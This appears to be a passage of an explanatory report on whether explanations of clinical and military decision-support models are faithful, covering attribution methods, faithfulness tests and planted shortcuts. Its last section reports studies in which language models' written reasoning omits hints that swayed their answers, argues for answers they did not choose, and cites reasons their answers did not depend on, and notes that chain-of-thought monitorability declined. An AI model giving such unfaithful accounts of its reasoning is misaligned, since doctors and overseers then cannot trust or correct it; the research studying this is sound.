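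Explanations can also differ because they describe different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three inputs differed, though each explanation may be faithful to its own model. A hospital that replaces its software could therefore get the same recommendations with different explanations.

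Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each follows from its own assumptions. This is fair when the question is how important the antibiotic order was. But there is only one answer to whether the alert would have sounded without the order, and anyone who can run the model can find it.

### What the impossibility results rule out

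Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied what a user can infer from an attribution about a model's behaviour near one case. A user might want to know whether a slightly higher lactate would raise the predicted risk, or whether the model responds to small changes in lactate at all. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up the separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

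For example, suppose two models predict risk from lactate alone, and both give a risk of 0.2 at the baseline lactate of 1 and 0.6 at the patient's lactate of 4. In the first model, risk rises steadily with lactate. In the second, it rises to 0.8 at a lactate of 3 and is falling by the time lactate reaches 4. Because lactate is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to be 0.4 in both models, even though a slightly higher lactate would raise the risk in the first and lower it in the second.

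Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, such pairs exist for every case and for any two kinds of nearby behaviour. A user who has only the attribution therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. A positive attribution does not show that increasing the input would increase the output, and an attribution of zero does not show that the input is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials for concluding from zero attributions that some eligibility rules were irrelevant.

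A theorem about the worst possible model might matter little for trained models, so the researchers tested some. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

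*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found something similar inside a language model. SHAP's ranking of 116 internal features had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effect of altering each feature, and close to zero with the direction of that effect.

The theorem has limits. SHAP still divides the difference from the baseline as designed, every method gives the right answer for a purely linear model, and the gradient is reliable for very tiny changes. The proof also assumes inputs that can vary continuously, so it doesn't cover the sepsis alert, whose inputs are zeros and ones. Most importantly, the theorem does not apply to someone who can run the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example in which about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten inputs, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a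 real effect. At 13 milliseconds a run, the speed of the foundation model in the heart-attack survey, this would take over four minutes, which is too long for an emergency alert but short enough for testing.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs separately fails even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that scoring them in groups can work. Grouping would suit the sepsis alert, where high lactate together with an antibiotic order adds 0.6 and a fast heart rate adds 0.1. No rule is needed for splitting the joint effect, and the doctor sees that the model uses lactate and the antibiotic order together.

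### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The ten clinicians in the study with the cholesterol statement rated SHAP's overview charts 4.5 out of 5 and LIME's charts 3.1. These scores measure how clear and useful the clinicians found the charts, whereas tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model's behaviour.

A deletion test removes inputs, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and records how fast the output falls. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall early. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the inputs in the same order, so the output should rise early. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same idea to a short list of inputs given as reasons. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the listed inputs, and should be large. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those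 inputs, and should be small.

Two explanations of the sepsis alert could both rank lactate first. One ranks the antibiotic order second, as SHAP does with the all-zero baseline. The other ranks heart rate second, which a doctor would find more natural, but it misses the reason the alert crossed its threshold.

| Test | Lactate, then antibiotic | Lactate, then heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion: risk after each removal, from 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
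| Insertion: risk after each addition, from 0.1 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 |
| Comprehensiveness of the first two (higher is better) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Sufficiency of the first two (lower is better) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Deletion and comprehensiveness slightly favour the misleading explanation. Once lactate is removed, removing the antibiotic order has no effect on the risk, but removing heart rate lowers it further. Insertion and sufficiency expose the mistake, because lactate and heart rate alone bring the risk only to 0.4, which would not set off the alert. A supplier that reported only a deletion score could make the worse explanation look better. These tests check only how the inputs are ranked, not the sizes of their attributions, so they cannot be used to choose between SHAP's 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and ablation's 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1.

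Removing an input means putting something in its place, and the model may react to the replacement, since a grey square on an X-ray is itself unusual. One remedy, called remove and retrain, deletes the supposedly important inputs from the training data and trains the model again. If accuracy drops sharply, those inputs carried useful information. But the retrained model is a different one, and Krishna and colleagues point out that people often need explanations for models they have no access to. Masked images pose another problem. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), they can produce the original output through different internal features, so an explanation can pass the test even though the network reached its original answer another way.

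### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two ways to test heat maps without removing anything from the image. In the first, they replaced a trained network's learned settings with random numbers, one layer after another, until nothing it had learned remained. A heat map that describes what the network learned should change beyond recognition. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could not have learned what distinguishes the classes, so its heat maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

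Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation and a version of Grad-CAM combined with it failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a good reason for answering "bird". A radiologist shown such a map would see the edges of the organs and might conclude that the network had examined them.

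The bird stayed visible in the Integrated Gradients maps after much of the network had been scrambled, but the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the original. A statistical comparison detected this change, which people looking at the maps could easily miss.

These checks can only rule methods out, because a map can change when the network changes and still be wrong about both versions. The results also depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed the first check when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it on specially built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. The failures in 2018 are still a good reason to run the check on a hospital's own scans before showing heat maps to its doctors.

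### Planted shortcuts

The tests so far lack a known right answer, but researchers can create one by planting a shortcut in the training data. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to a share of the training images. It varied that share across 11 levels from 0% to 100% and trained a separate model at each level. As the block became more common, the models relied on it more and did worse on clean images. A faithful explanation method should therefore give less credit to the real contents of the image as the share rises.

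In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a November preprint, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) used planted shortcuts to test whether plausible explanations are also faithful. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image, and it matched the right answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of cases. They measured plausibility as the share of the attribution that fell on the garment. To measure fidelity, their word for faithfulness, they removed parts of the image from most to least important, then in reverse, and compared how long the network kept its original answer.

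They then tried to make the networks use the garment. Some training methods penalised the network when its heat map highlighted areas outside the garment. These methods raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer matched the answer. Another method trained the network on extra images that showed only the garment. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and reduced reliance on the shortcut more, but improved plausibility only modestly.

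When the background matched the answer 95% of the time, training on garment-only images made a network more accurate and more reliant on the garment, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. When the coloured square matched the answer 95% of the time, combining all the training methods improved accuracy, reliance on the garment and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues think the training shifted the explanations towards the garment more than it shifted the network. Before this training, the heat maps could be highly faithful because they pointed to the square in the corner, although no person would accept the square as a reason for calling something a shoe.

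The experiment used small artificial images, and its fidelity score has the usual problems of methods that remove parts of a picture, although a second way of altering the pixels gave similar results. It is still good evidence that plausibility and fidelity have to be measured separately. It also suggests a procurement risk. If a hospital accepts software because radiologists like its heat maps, the supplier can meet that standard by training the maps to look right while the model keeps using the shortcut. Post-hoc explainers can also be manipulated to give an acceptable account of a model that behaves quite differently.

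A hospital could use this method in its own acceptance tests. It could add a fake ward code that predicts sepsis to a copy of the training data, train a model on the copy, and check that the explanation ranks the code first. This would test the explainer on a model built for the purpose, but the model in use may have shortcuts that the test did not cover. If a tester suspects that the model relies on a particular input, the most direct check is to change that input and run the model again. For the antibiotic order in the sepsis alert, this takes one extra prediction.

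## Explaining why one option is ranked above another

Many decision support systems produce a ranked list of drugs, tests, targets or plans. The operator wants to know why the system put A above B, and sometimes why an option they expected is missing. A review of user studies by Zhang and colleagues lists "why-not" and "what-else" among the questions that explanations can address. An answer to "why A and not B" is a contrastive explanation, though *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) calls it "comparative" when it concerns a ranking.

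An explanation of why option A is ranked above option B has to account for the difference between their scores. A list of reasons for A is not enough, because the same reasons may support B. If a patient has a bacterial infection, an attribution for antibiotic A might list the infection as the most important factor, yet antibiotic B may treat it equally well. The infection would then add the same amount to both scores and cancel out in a contrastive explanation.

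### A near tie between two drugs

Suppose a system scores each drug by its expected benefit minus 0.4 times its risk of kidney damage, with both measured from 0 to 1.

| | Drug A | Drug B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Kidney risk (0.3 for A, 0.1 for B), times −0.4 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Score | 0.68 | 0.66 | +0.02 |

If the screen gives "A is more effective" as the reason, that is true and is why A comes first, but the doctor would not learn that A's higher kidney risk cancels four-fifths of its advantage. If *w* is the weight on kidney risk, A's lead is 0.1 − 0.2*w*, so B comes first when *w* is above 0.5. At a weight of 0.6, for example, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.64.

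The weight is a value judgement about how much benefit to give up to protect the kidneys. A doctor whose patient has only one kidney might reasonably want a higher weight than the developer chose. Small errors in the estimates can also change the order. If A's kidney risk were 0.36 instead of 0.30, B would lead even at the original weight, and few models can estimate one patient's risk that precisely. A useful explanation would therefore show the gap between the options, the weight, and the point where the order reverses.

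Comparing A with B doesn't show which drugs the system left out. A drug C with a benefit of 0.9 and a kidney risk of 0.2 would score 0.82 and rank first, but the system may have excluded it because the patient's record mentions an allergy. If the allergy entry is wrong, the omission matters far more than the order of A and B. C might also be missing because the hospital doesn't stock it or because the developers never included it. A short list of excluded drugs that would have scored well, with the rule that excluded each, would help the doctor catch such mistakes.

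This way of ranking is called content-based scoring, because the system works from named properties of each option. If the screen shows the numbers the system used, the calculation is the explanation. But the benefit of 0.8 may come from an opaque model, and then the doctor can follow only the last step.

### Patients who resemble this one

Neighbourhood methods look for past patients similar to the current one and recommend what those patients received. The score for drug *i* is a weighted average:

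score(*i*) = Σ sim(*v*) × *r*(*v*, *i*) / Σ sim(*v*)

The sums run over the similar patients *v*. The term sim(*v*) measures how closely patient *v* resembles the current one, and *r*(*v*, *i*) is 1 if that patient received the drug and 0 if not. Suppose there are three such patients, with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The first two received drug A, and the last two received drug B. A scores 1.5/2.0, or 0.75, and B scores 1.1/2.0, or 0.55. A comes first because the closest match received A and not B. Without that patient, A would fall to 0.55 and B would rise to 1.

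"Similar patients received this" accurately summarises the system's calculation, but it leaves out how the system measures similarity. Two patients with the same diagnosis codes may have very different kidney function. The explanation also describes what doctors prescribed, which is not always what worked, as one doctor in Düvel and colleagues' sepsis study complained.

*Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026) points out that a past case can be relevant without supporting every drug in it. For example, another patient with the same pneumonia may also have been taking a drug for gout. The paper's proposed system weighs past cases separately for each drug, then uses them to make limited corrections to an initial prescription. Showing a list of similar patients would help explain the corrections, but not the initial prescription.

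Systems that recommend tests and scans can work in much the same way, and their rankings depend heavily on the choice of statistic. Suppose doctors order a blood count for 90% of all patients and 92% of those with chest pain. They order troponin, a test for heart damage, for 10% of all patients and 70% of those with chest pain. A system that ranks tests by how often doctors order them for chest pain puts the blood count first. A system that ranks them by how that rate compares with the rate for all patients puts troponin first, because doctors order it seven times as often for chest pain. "Doctors often order this for chest pain" is true of both tests, so it doesn't explain why either system ranks one above the other.

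### Factors without names

Matrix factorisation, a standard method for recommending films and products, represents each person and each option by a short list of numbers called factors. The system learns the factors from past choices. To score an option, it multiplies each of the person's factors by the option's corresponding factor and adds up the results.

With two factors, a patient might have the values (2, 1), drug A (1, 3) and drug B (2, 0). Drug A scores 2×1 + 1×3 = 5, and drug B scores 2×2 + 1×0 = 4. Even if drugs for severe infections score highly on the second factor, it may be misleading to name it "severe infection" and tell the doctor that this is why A came first.

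But a developer could rotate all the lists by the same angle without changing any score. One such rotation turns the patient into (0.4, 2.2), drug A into (−1.8, 2.6) and drug B into (1.2, 1.6). The drugs still score 5 and 4, but the factors now contribute −0.72 and 5.72 to A's score instead of 2 and 3. Both versions make identical predictions, so nobody can tell from the data which is right. Any name for a factor is therefore an interpretation that someone added after training.

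Developers have tried to work around this by borrowing explanations from simpler methods. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) describes an earlier design that trained the factors towards recommending neighbouring items, so that neighbour-based explanations would fit better. It warns that such constraints may make the recommendations less precise. A developer can also run a neighbourhood method alongside the factor model and show its reason whenever both recommend the same drug. That reason is added afterwards and may not explain the factor model's choice, since two methods can recommend the same drug for different reasons.

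### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "pneumonia, treated by, drug A". A path from the patient's diagnosis to the drug reads like a medical reason. If the system finds drugs by following such paths, the path is part of the calculation, although a learned score usually decides which paths count most. The path played no part in the choice if another model chose the drug and the software looked for a path afterwards. A large medical graph is likely to contain some path to almost any plausible drug, probably including drug B, so a path may show why drug A was a candidate but not why it ranked above drug B.

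The system in *RES-MR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) retrieves facts from a graph, including those linked directly to the patient's diagnoses and procedures and others that resemble the clinical note. It gives these facts to a language model, which writes out its reasoning and a list of drugs. The doctor can check the facts, but seeing them on the screen doesn't establish that they affected the choice. To find out, a tester would have to remove a fact and see whether the list changed.

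### The smallest change that reverses the order

Counterfactual methods for recommenders look for the smallest part of a person's record whose removal would put something else first. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (2021) presents a method called ACCENT, which estimates how much each past entry adds to A's lead over B. It removes the most influential entries first and stops when:

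Σ I(*zₖ*, *ŷ*_A − *ŷ*_B) > *ŷ*_A − *ŷ*_B

Here *ŷ*_A and *ŷ*_B are the two scores, and I is the estimated influence of entry *zₖ* on the gap between them. If A leads by 0.10 and three entries add 0.07, 0.05 and 0.02 to that lead, removing the first two is enough to put B ahead, because together they add 0.12. ACCENT repeats this with other options from the original list in place of B and reports the smallest set of entries it finds.

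A tester can check such an explanation by removing the entries and rerunning the model, as with the sepsis alert, although the explanation does not describe the steps of the calculation. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) turns this into a test that scores an explanation higher the more its removal pushes the recommended item out of first place. Developers can instead change the option and leave the person's record as it is. *Reinforced Path Reasoning for Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2022) looks for the smallest set of an item's attributes that would have to change for another item to replace it. In a hospital, the result might be that B would have come first if A were available only as a drip.

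Varasteh and colleagues trained a model to find the entries that put one item above another. They compared each user's top recommendation with a random one from the next nine, using data on films, music and Pinterest images. Removing the entries their main method selected reversed the order for 77% to 92% of users, depending on the dataset and recommender. Successful reversals required removing between 7 and 24 entries on average. The method removed entries only in the order of its own importance scores, so smaller sets that reverse the order may exist.

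In one example, the recommender ranked *Alien* above *Braveheart* for an invented user. Removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the user's history reversed the order. The history also contained *Apollo 13*, *Mission to Mars* and *War of the Worlds*, but these had much lower importance scores. The explanation "You like films about space" would have sounded right to most people but missed much of what the model relied on.

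Some reversals depend on entries that almost everyone has. When the researchers excluded the most popular 15% of items from the explanations, the share of music listeners for whom the method worked fell from more than 80% to about 25%. Similarly, a doctor might be told, accurately but unhelpfully, that A would not have come first if the patient had never had a routine blood test.

Long lists are also hard to use. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of finding sets of films whose removal would push another film out of a user's top five. The average set contained between 10 and 21 films, and at most 7% of successful sets had fewer than three. They then asked language models to summarise each set in a phrase such as "comedy and drama films from 1990s". Classifiers trained on human judgements gave the summaries average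 scores of 0.59 to 0.91 for language, but only 0.29 to 0.52 for how correctly they described the removed films.

The summaries were also barely more specific to the removed films than to the rest of the user's history. One, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", received full marks for language but fitted the films left in the history better than the removed ones. The language models saw only genres and release years, so richer data might help. Even so, shortening a tested counterfactual for the screen can turn it into a plausible but wrong explanation.

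### What recommender research set out to measure

Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims an explanation can have:

- transparency: show how the system arrives at its recommendations
- scrutability: give users a way to point out the system's mistakes
- trust: make users more confident in the system
- effectiveness: help users choose well
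- persuasiveness: get users to accept what the system recommends
- efficiency: speed up users' decisions
- satisfaction: make the system easier or more pleasant to use.

An explanation can achieve several of these aims without being faithful. Tintarev and Masthoff's example, "It is a funny comedy", may help someone choose a film even if the system recommended it because similar users liked it. The aims can also conflict, as when a persuasive explanation leads to a worse choice.

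In an influential study from 2000, Herlocker and colleagues showed users of the film site MovieLens different explanations and asked how likely they would be to see the film, which measures persuasion. According to Tintarev and Masthoff, mentioning a favourite actor was strongly persuasive, although people's reactions varied a lot. Later researchers who tried to measure decision quality often measured something else. One group asked users which style of justification they preferred, which is closer to measuring satisfaction. Another counted how often the first suggestion was acceptable, which mixes the quality of the decision with its speed.

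Tintarev and Masthoff prefer Bilgic and Mooney's measure of effectiveness, in which people rate an item from its explanation, try it, and rate it again. An explanation is effective if the two ratings are close. Tintarev and Masthoff used this approach to test whether explanations that mentioned the features each user cared about would help people choose films and cameras. Contrary to their expectations, personalising the explanations made them less effective, though it may have made people more satisfied.

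None of the 19 earlier evaluations in their overview comes from medicine or defence, and even the better measure is hard to transfer to those fields. A film viewer is the authority on whether the film was good, but a doctor doesn't take the drug, and if the patient recovers on drug A, the doctor still doesn't know what drug B would have done. A targeting officer may never find out whom a strike hit. The stakes also differ, since a person persuaded to see a bad film loses an evening, while a persuasive explanation of the wrong drug can injure a patient who never saw the explanation.

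Persuasion has also long been an aim of explanation in medicine. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) trace an earlier list of aims to Buchanan and Shortliffe's work on expert systems, which named debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Of these, debugging most clearly needs a faithful explanation.

### Recent medication recommenders

Recent medication recommenders often give a reason for each drug. *MediRec* (2025), a system for Chinese hospital records, sums up the patient's condition and then links the drugs to treatment goals and to how they work in the body. The paper supports its claim of interpretability with a case study of a 68-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and narrowed coronary arteries, and concludes that the recommendations generally fit clinical logic. This is evidence that the reasons are plausible, but testing whether they are faithful would require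 changing the man's record and checking whether the drugs changed as the reasons implied.

Wang and colleagues wanted doctors to be able to verify their system's reasoning step by step. To create training examples, they gave GPT-5 the patient's details, the facts from the graph and the drugs that doctors had prescribed, and had it write reasoning that led to those drugs. They then trained their own model to produce similar reasoning followed by the drugs. GPT-5 had the prescription before it wrote the reasoning, so these examples teach the model how to justify a prescription. They may also teach it how to choose one, but convincing reasoning from the model would not establish that it has learned to do so.

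Wang and colleagues also address the weight on risk, which decided the order of the two drugs above. They criticise systems that apply the same safety penalty to everyone, since a healthy young patient may tolerate aggressive treatment of high blood pressure that would harm a frail older one. Their system sets a separate risk limit for each patient, which makes medical sense. But it calculates this limit from learned representations of drugs, split into efficacy and risk parts, which a doctor cannot read as easily as a single weight of 0.4. If the system set the limit too high for a frail patient, a doctor could not tell from even a good account of how each drug works.

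*HADRec* (2026) comes closer to testing the model's reasons. It deleted diabetes from a real patient's record, and the system stopped recommending diabetes drugs. Deleting high blood pressure had a similar effect on drugs for that condition. This is good evidence that the model used both diagnoses for this patient. Some other drug groups, including laxatives and potassium supplements, stayed on the list with fairly high confidence in every version of the record. They may have been appropriate for the patient's other conditions, or the system may recommend them to nearly everyone. Further deletions could help settle this. The test also works with whole groups of drugs, so it doesn't explain why one diabetes drug should rank above another.

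Models do not always respond sensibly when a patient's record changes. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 models on rules about when a drug is unsafe. On average, they correctly applied a rule in 57.7% of cases where the patient's details called for it, but correctly withdrew it in only 37.1% of cases where the details no longer did. This gap appeared in 25 of the 28 models, and medical training did not remove it. If a system warns against drug A "because of poor kidney function" and still warns against it when kidney function is normal, poor kidney function was not the reason. The warning may reflect a familiar association between the drug and kidney damage, and it could lead the system to rank A below B for patients who would do better on A.

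### Ranking targets and plans

Military systems also rank options. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes software that could show an officer in charge of artillery and missiles which threats to engage first and which units are best placed to do it. It reports that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. With a smaller staff, probably fewer people can recall why one target ranks above another, so the system has to store the reasons.

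Planning air strikes is more complicated because the options compete for the same resources. Planners match targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews and refuelling tankers, in a 72-hour cycle. They often cannot give every target its best match, so they have to revise the plan until it works. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think algorithms like those parcel companies use would suit this task.

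When a plan combines several choices, the reason for one may lie in another. Suppose aircraft 1 has a 90% chance of destroying target X and an 80% chance of destroying target Y, while aircraft 2 has a 70% chance against X and only 10% against Y. An officer might ask why the software did not send aircraft 1 to X. That would leave Y to aircraft 2, and the plan would destroy one target on average. Sending aircraft 1 to Y and aircraft 2 to X raises the average to 1.5. The officer needs to see that moving aircraft 1 to X would gain 0.2 there and lose 0.7 at Y, which a chart of aircraft 1's performance against X would not show.

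Whole courses of action are harder to compare. Army staffs often score each plan in a table, on criteria such as speed and risk, and give each criterion a weight. If software fills in the table, the officer can check the arithmetic and find the weight at which another plan would win, as the doctor could with the two drugs. But the scores may come from a simulation or a language model, and an officer who sees a risk score of 0.3 cannot tell what produced it. Little public research seems to test explanations of such rankings, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that secrecy limits what they know about the systems in use.

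Omissions are also harder to explain in military planning. A hospital has a finite list of drugs, so software can give a reason for each one it leaves out, but nobody can list every possible military plan. If software generates and ranks five plans, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the ranking won't reveal a better plan that the software never generated. Officers could look for one by entering their own plans and having the software score them the same way.

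## Language models that state their own reasons

A language model that proposes a plan or a prescription can also write a reason for it, without a separate explanation method such as SHAP. The reason often reads like one a consultant or a staff officer would write, but the model produces it the same way it produces all its text, by repeatedly calculating what is likely to come next given everything written so far. After the words "I recommend piperacillin/tazobactam because", it continues with the kind of reason that usually follows such a recommendation. That reason may draw on the same internal calculation that produced the drug's name, but nothing in the model's design guarantees this.

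A reason that a language model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer. Reasoning text written before or with the answer, called a chain of thought, can affect the answer because the model takes its own earlier words as input. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether it does by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, and checking whether the final answer changed. The answer often changed on some tasks. On others it hardly ever did, so the model probably did not need the reasoning for those tasks.

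Models will also argue for answers they did not choose. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model to make choices with no agreed right answer, such as between better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began the reply themselves with the option the model had rejected, and in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for it. It did so only 3% of the time when the inserted answer was plainly wrong, such as a false capital city. Choosing between two acceptable antibiotics is more like the first kind of choice, so a model that writes a persuasive case for drug A could probably have written one for drug B.

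### Hints that changed the answer

Researchers usually don't know why a model gave an answer, but they can add a hint to the prompt that sways the answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of reasoning questions. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user mentioned which answer they favoured. These hints cut accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

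Both hints have everyday equivalents. A doctor might type "probably viral?" at the end of a question, and a staff officer might list the commander's favourite plan first. If the model's answer matches the hint and includes clinical or tactical reasons, the operator may take it as an independent second opinion, even though the hint partly shaped it.

Those two models were not specially trained to write long chains of thought. Anthropic repeated the experiment on models that were, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It asked them questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so an explanation's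 length is not evidence that it is faithful.

These hints were easy to use without any written reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the hints harder, so that a model had to work through several steps to get the answer from one. The chains of thought then almost always revealed that the model had used the hint. A chain of thought is therefore more useful as evidence when the problem is too hard to solve without one, as a complicated logistics plan might be, than when the model is making a familiar diagnosis that may need no written reasoning. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that chains of thought had become less monitorable in newer models, meaning that it is harder to tell from them what a model is doing.

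### Deleting the stated reasons one at a time

In the September preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) looked for unfaithful reasons in medical answers without planting a hint. They gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model wrote out its reasoning, chose an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then deleted these concepts from the question one at a time, asking it again after each deletion to see whether the answer changed. A model's score for a question is the share of its cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer.

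Bolla and colleagues found that deleting a concept the model had cited changed its answer in only 23.3% of cases. The average score was 0.212 when the original answer was correct and 0.398 when it was wrong. They call this difference the correctness paradox, and suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language.

The paper's worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini was asked what doctors were most likely to find when they examined the baby further. It chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which controls calcium in the blood, because it attributed the defects to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can cause all of them.

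| Concept the model cited | Answer after deleting it |
|---|---|
| Unusual facial features (the jaw and palate) | Unchanged |
| Heart defect | Changed to a sign of blocked bowel |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed |

Three of the five deletions changed the answer, so the score is 0.6. The paper calls the other two concepts post-hoc rationalisations.

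The last two rows are odd. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own diagnosis and doesn't appear in the question as printed, so the researchers had nothing to delete. The parathyroid problem appears only in the answer the model had chosen, and if the researchers deleted it there, the model would almost have had to choose another answer. The remaining three items are facts about the baby and her mother, and the heart defect was the only one of them whose deletion changed the answer.

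### Why an answer can survive a deletion

A model can use a finding and still give the same answer without it. Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack if a patient has either a raised troponin or a typical change on the heart tracing, and this patient has both. Deleting either finding leaves the other, so the diagnosis stays the same and the score is 0 out of 2, even though the model used both findings as it said. Removing inputs one at a time misses the effect of both findings here, whereas in the sepsis alert it counted the joint effect of lactate and the antibiotic order twice, because the two had to occur together.

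The same thing happens whenever a case has more evidence than the decision needs. For example, a model might give each relevant finding two points and make a diagnosis at five. An easy case has four findings, worth eight points. Deleting any one finding leaves six points, so the diagnosis stands and the score is 0. A harder case has three findings, worth six points. Deleting any one leaves four, so the diagnosis changes and the score is 1. The scores differ even though the model followed the same rule in both cases and described it equally honestly.

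MiniMax-M2.5, one of the six models Bolla and colleagues tested, scored 0.035 on questions that most of the models answered correctly and 0.382 on the hardest. They also asked each question ten times and found lower scores where a model kept giving the same answer (a correlation of −0.466). They read this as a warning about shortcuts, but the paper's figures fit another explanation equally well. A model with plenty of evidence, as on an easy question, would also give consistent answers that survive deletions. This alone would give correct answers lower scores, because models tend to be right on easy questions.

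Random variation affects the scores in the opposite direction. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, even when nothing has been deleted from it. Across ten runs of each unchanged question, an average of about 12% of a model's runs differed from its usual answer. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini reworded each question three times and the models answered the new versions.

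| Model | Answer changed after deleting one cited concept | Runs of the unchanged question that departed from the usual answer | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 33% | 8% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% | 51% |
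| Average | 25% | 12% | 22.5% |

OpenBioLLM-8B departed from its usual answer so often that chance could explain nearly all the changes that followed the deletion of a supposed reason. MedGemma-27B rarely departed from its usual answer, so most of its changes after deletions were probably real effects. For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting a supposed reason did, but rewording can remove information too. One reworded version of the newborn question, as printed, replaces the small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features", and GPT-4o-mini changed its answer on that version.

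The paper's tables are also inconsistent. The six models' scores average 0.25, not 0.233, and averaging the scores for correct and incorrect answers, weighted by the number of each, also gives 0.25. One table marks MedGemma's difference between correct and incorrect answers as statistically significant, but the note below it contradicts this. Another lists MiniMax's answers as the most consistent, at 0.93, although MedGemma has 0.96 elsewhere. These inconsistencies don't reverse the main result, but the exact figures deserve little weight. The models are also small or old by the standards of September 2026. GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, so its score may not apply to what a hospital would buy now.

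The experiment establishes that these models' answers seldom depended on any single concept they cited. If a doctor reads that a model based its diagnosis on four findings and then discovers that one is wrong, the doctor cannot assume that the model would have given a different diagnosis without it. The figures are much weaker evidence that three-quarters of the reasons were made up afterwards. To test that, researchers would have to delete all the cited concepts together, compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of uncited ones, and repeat each question enough times to average out random changes in the answers. Bolla and colleagues list deleting several concepts at once as future work.

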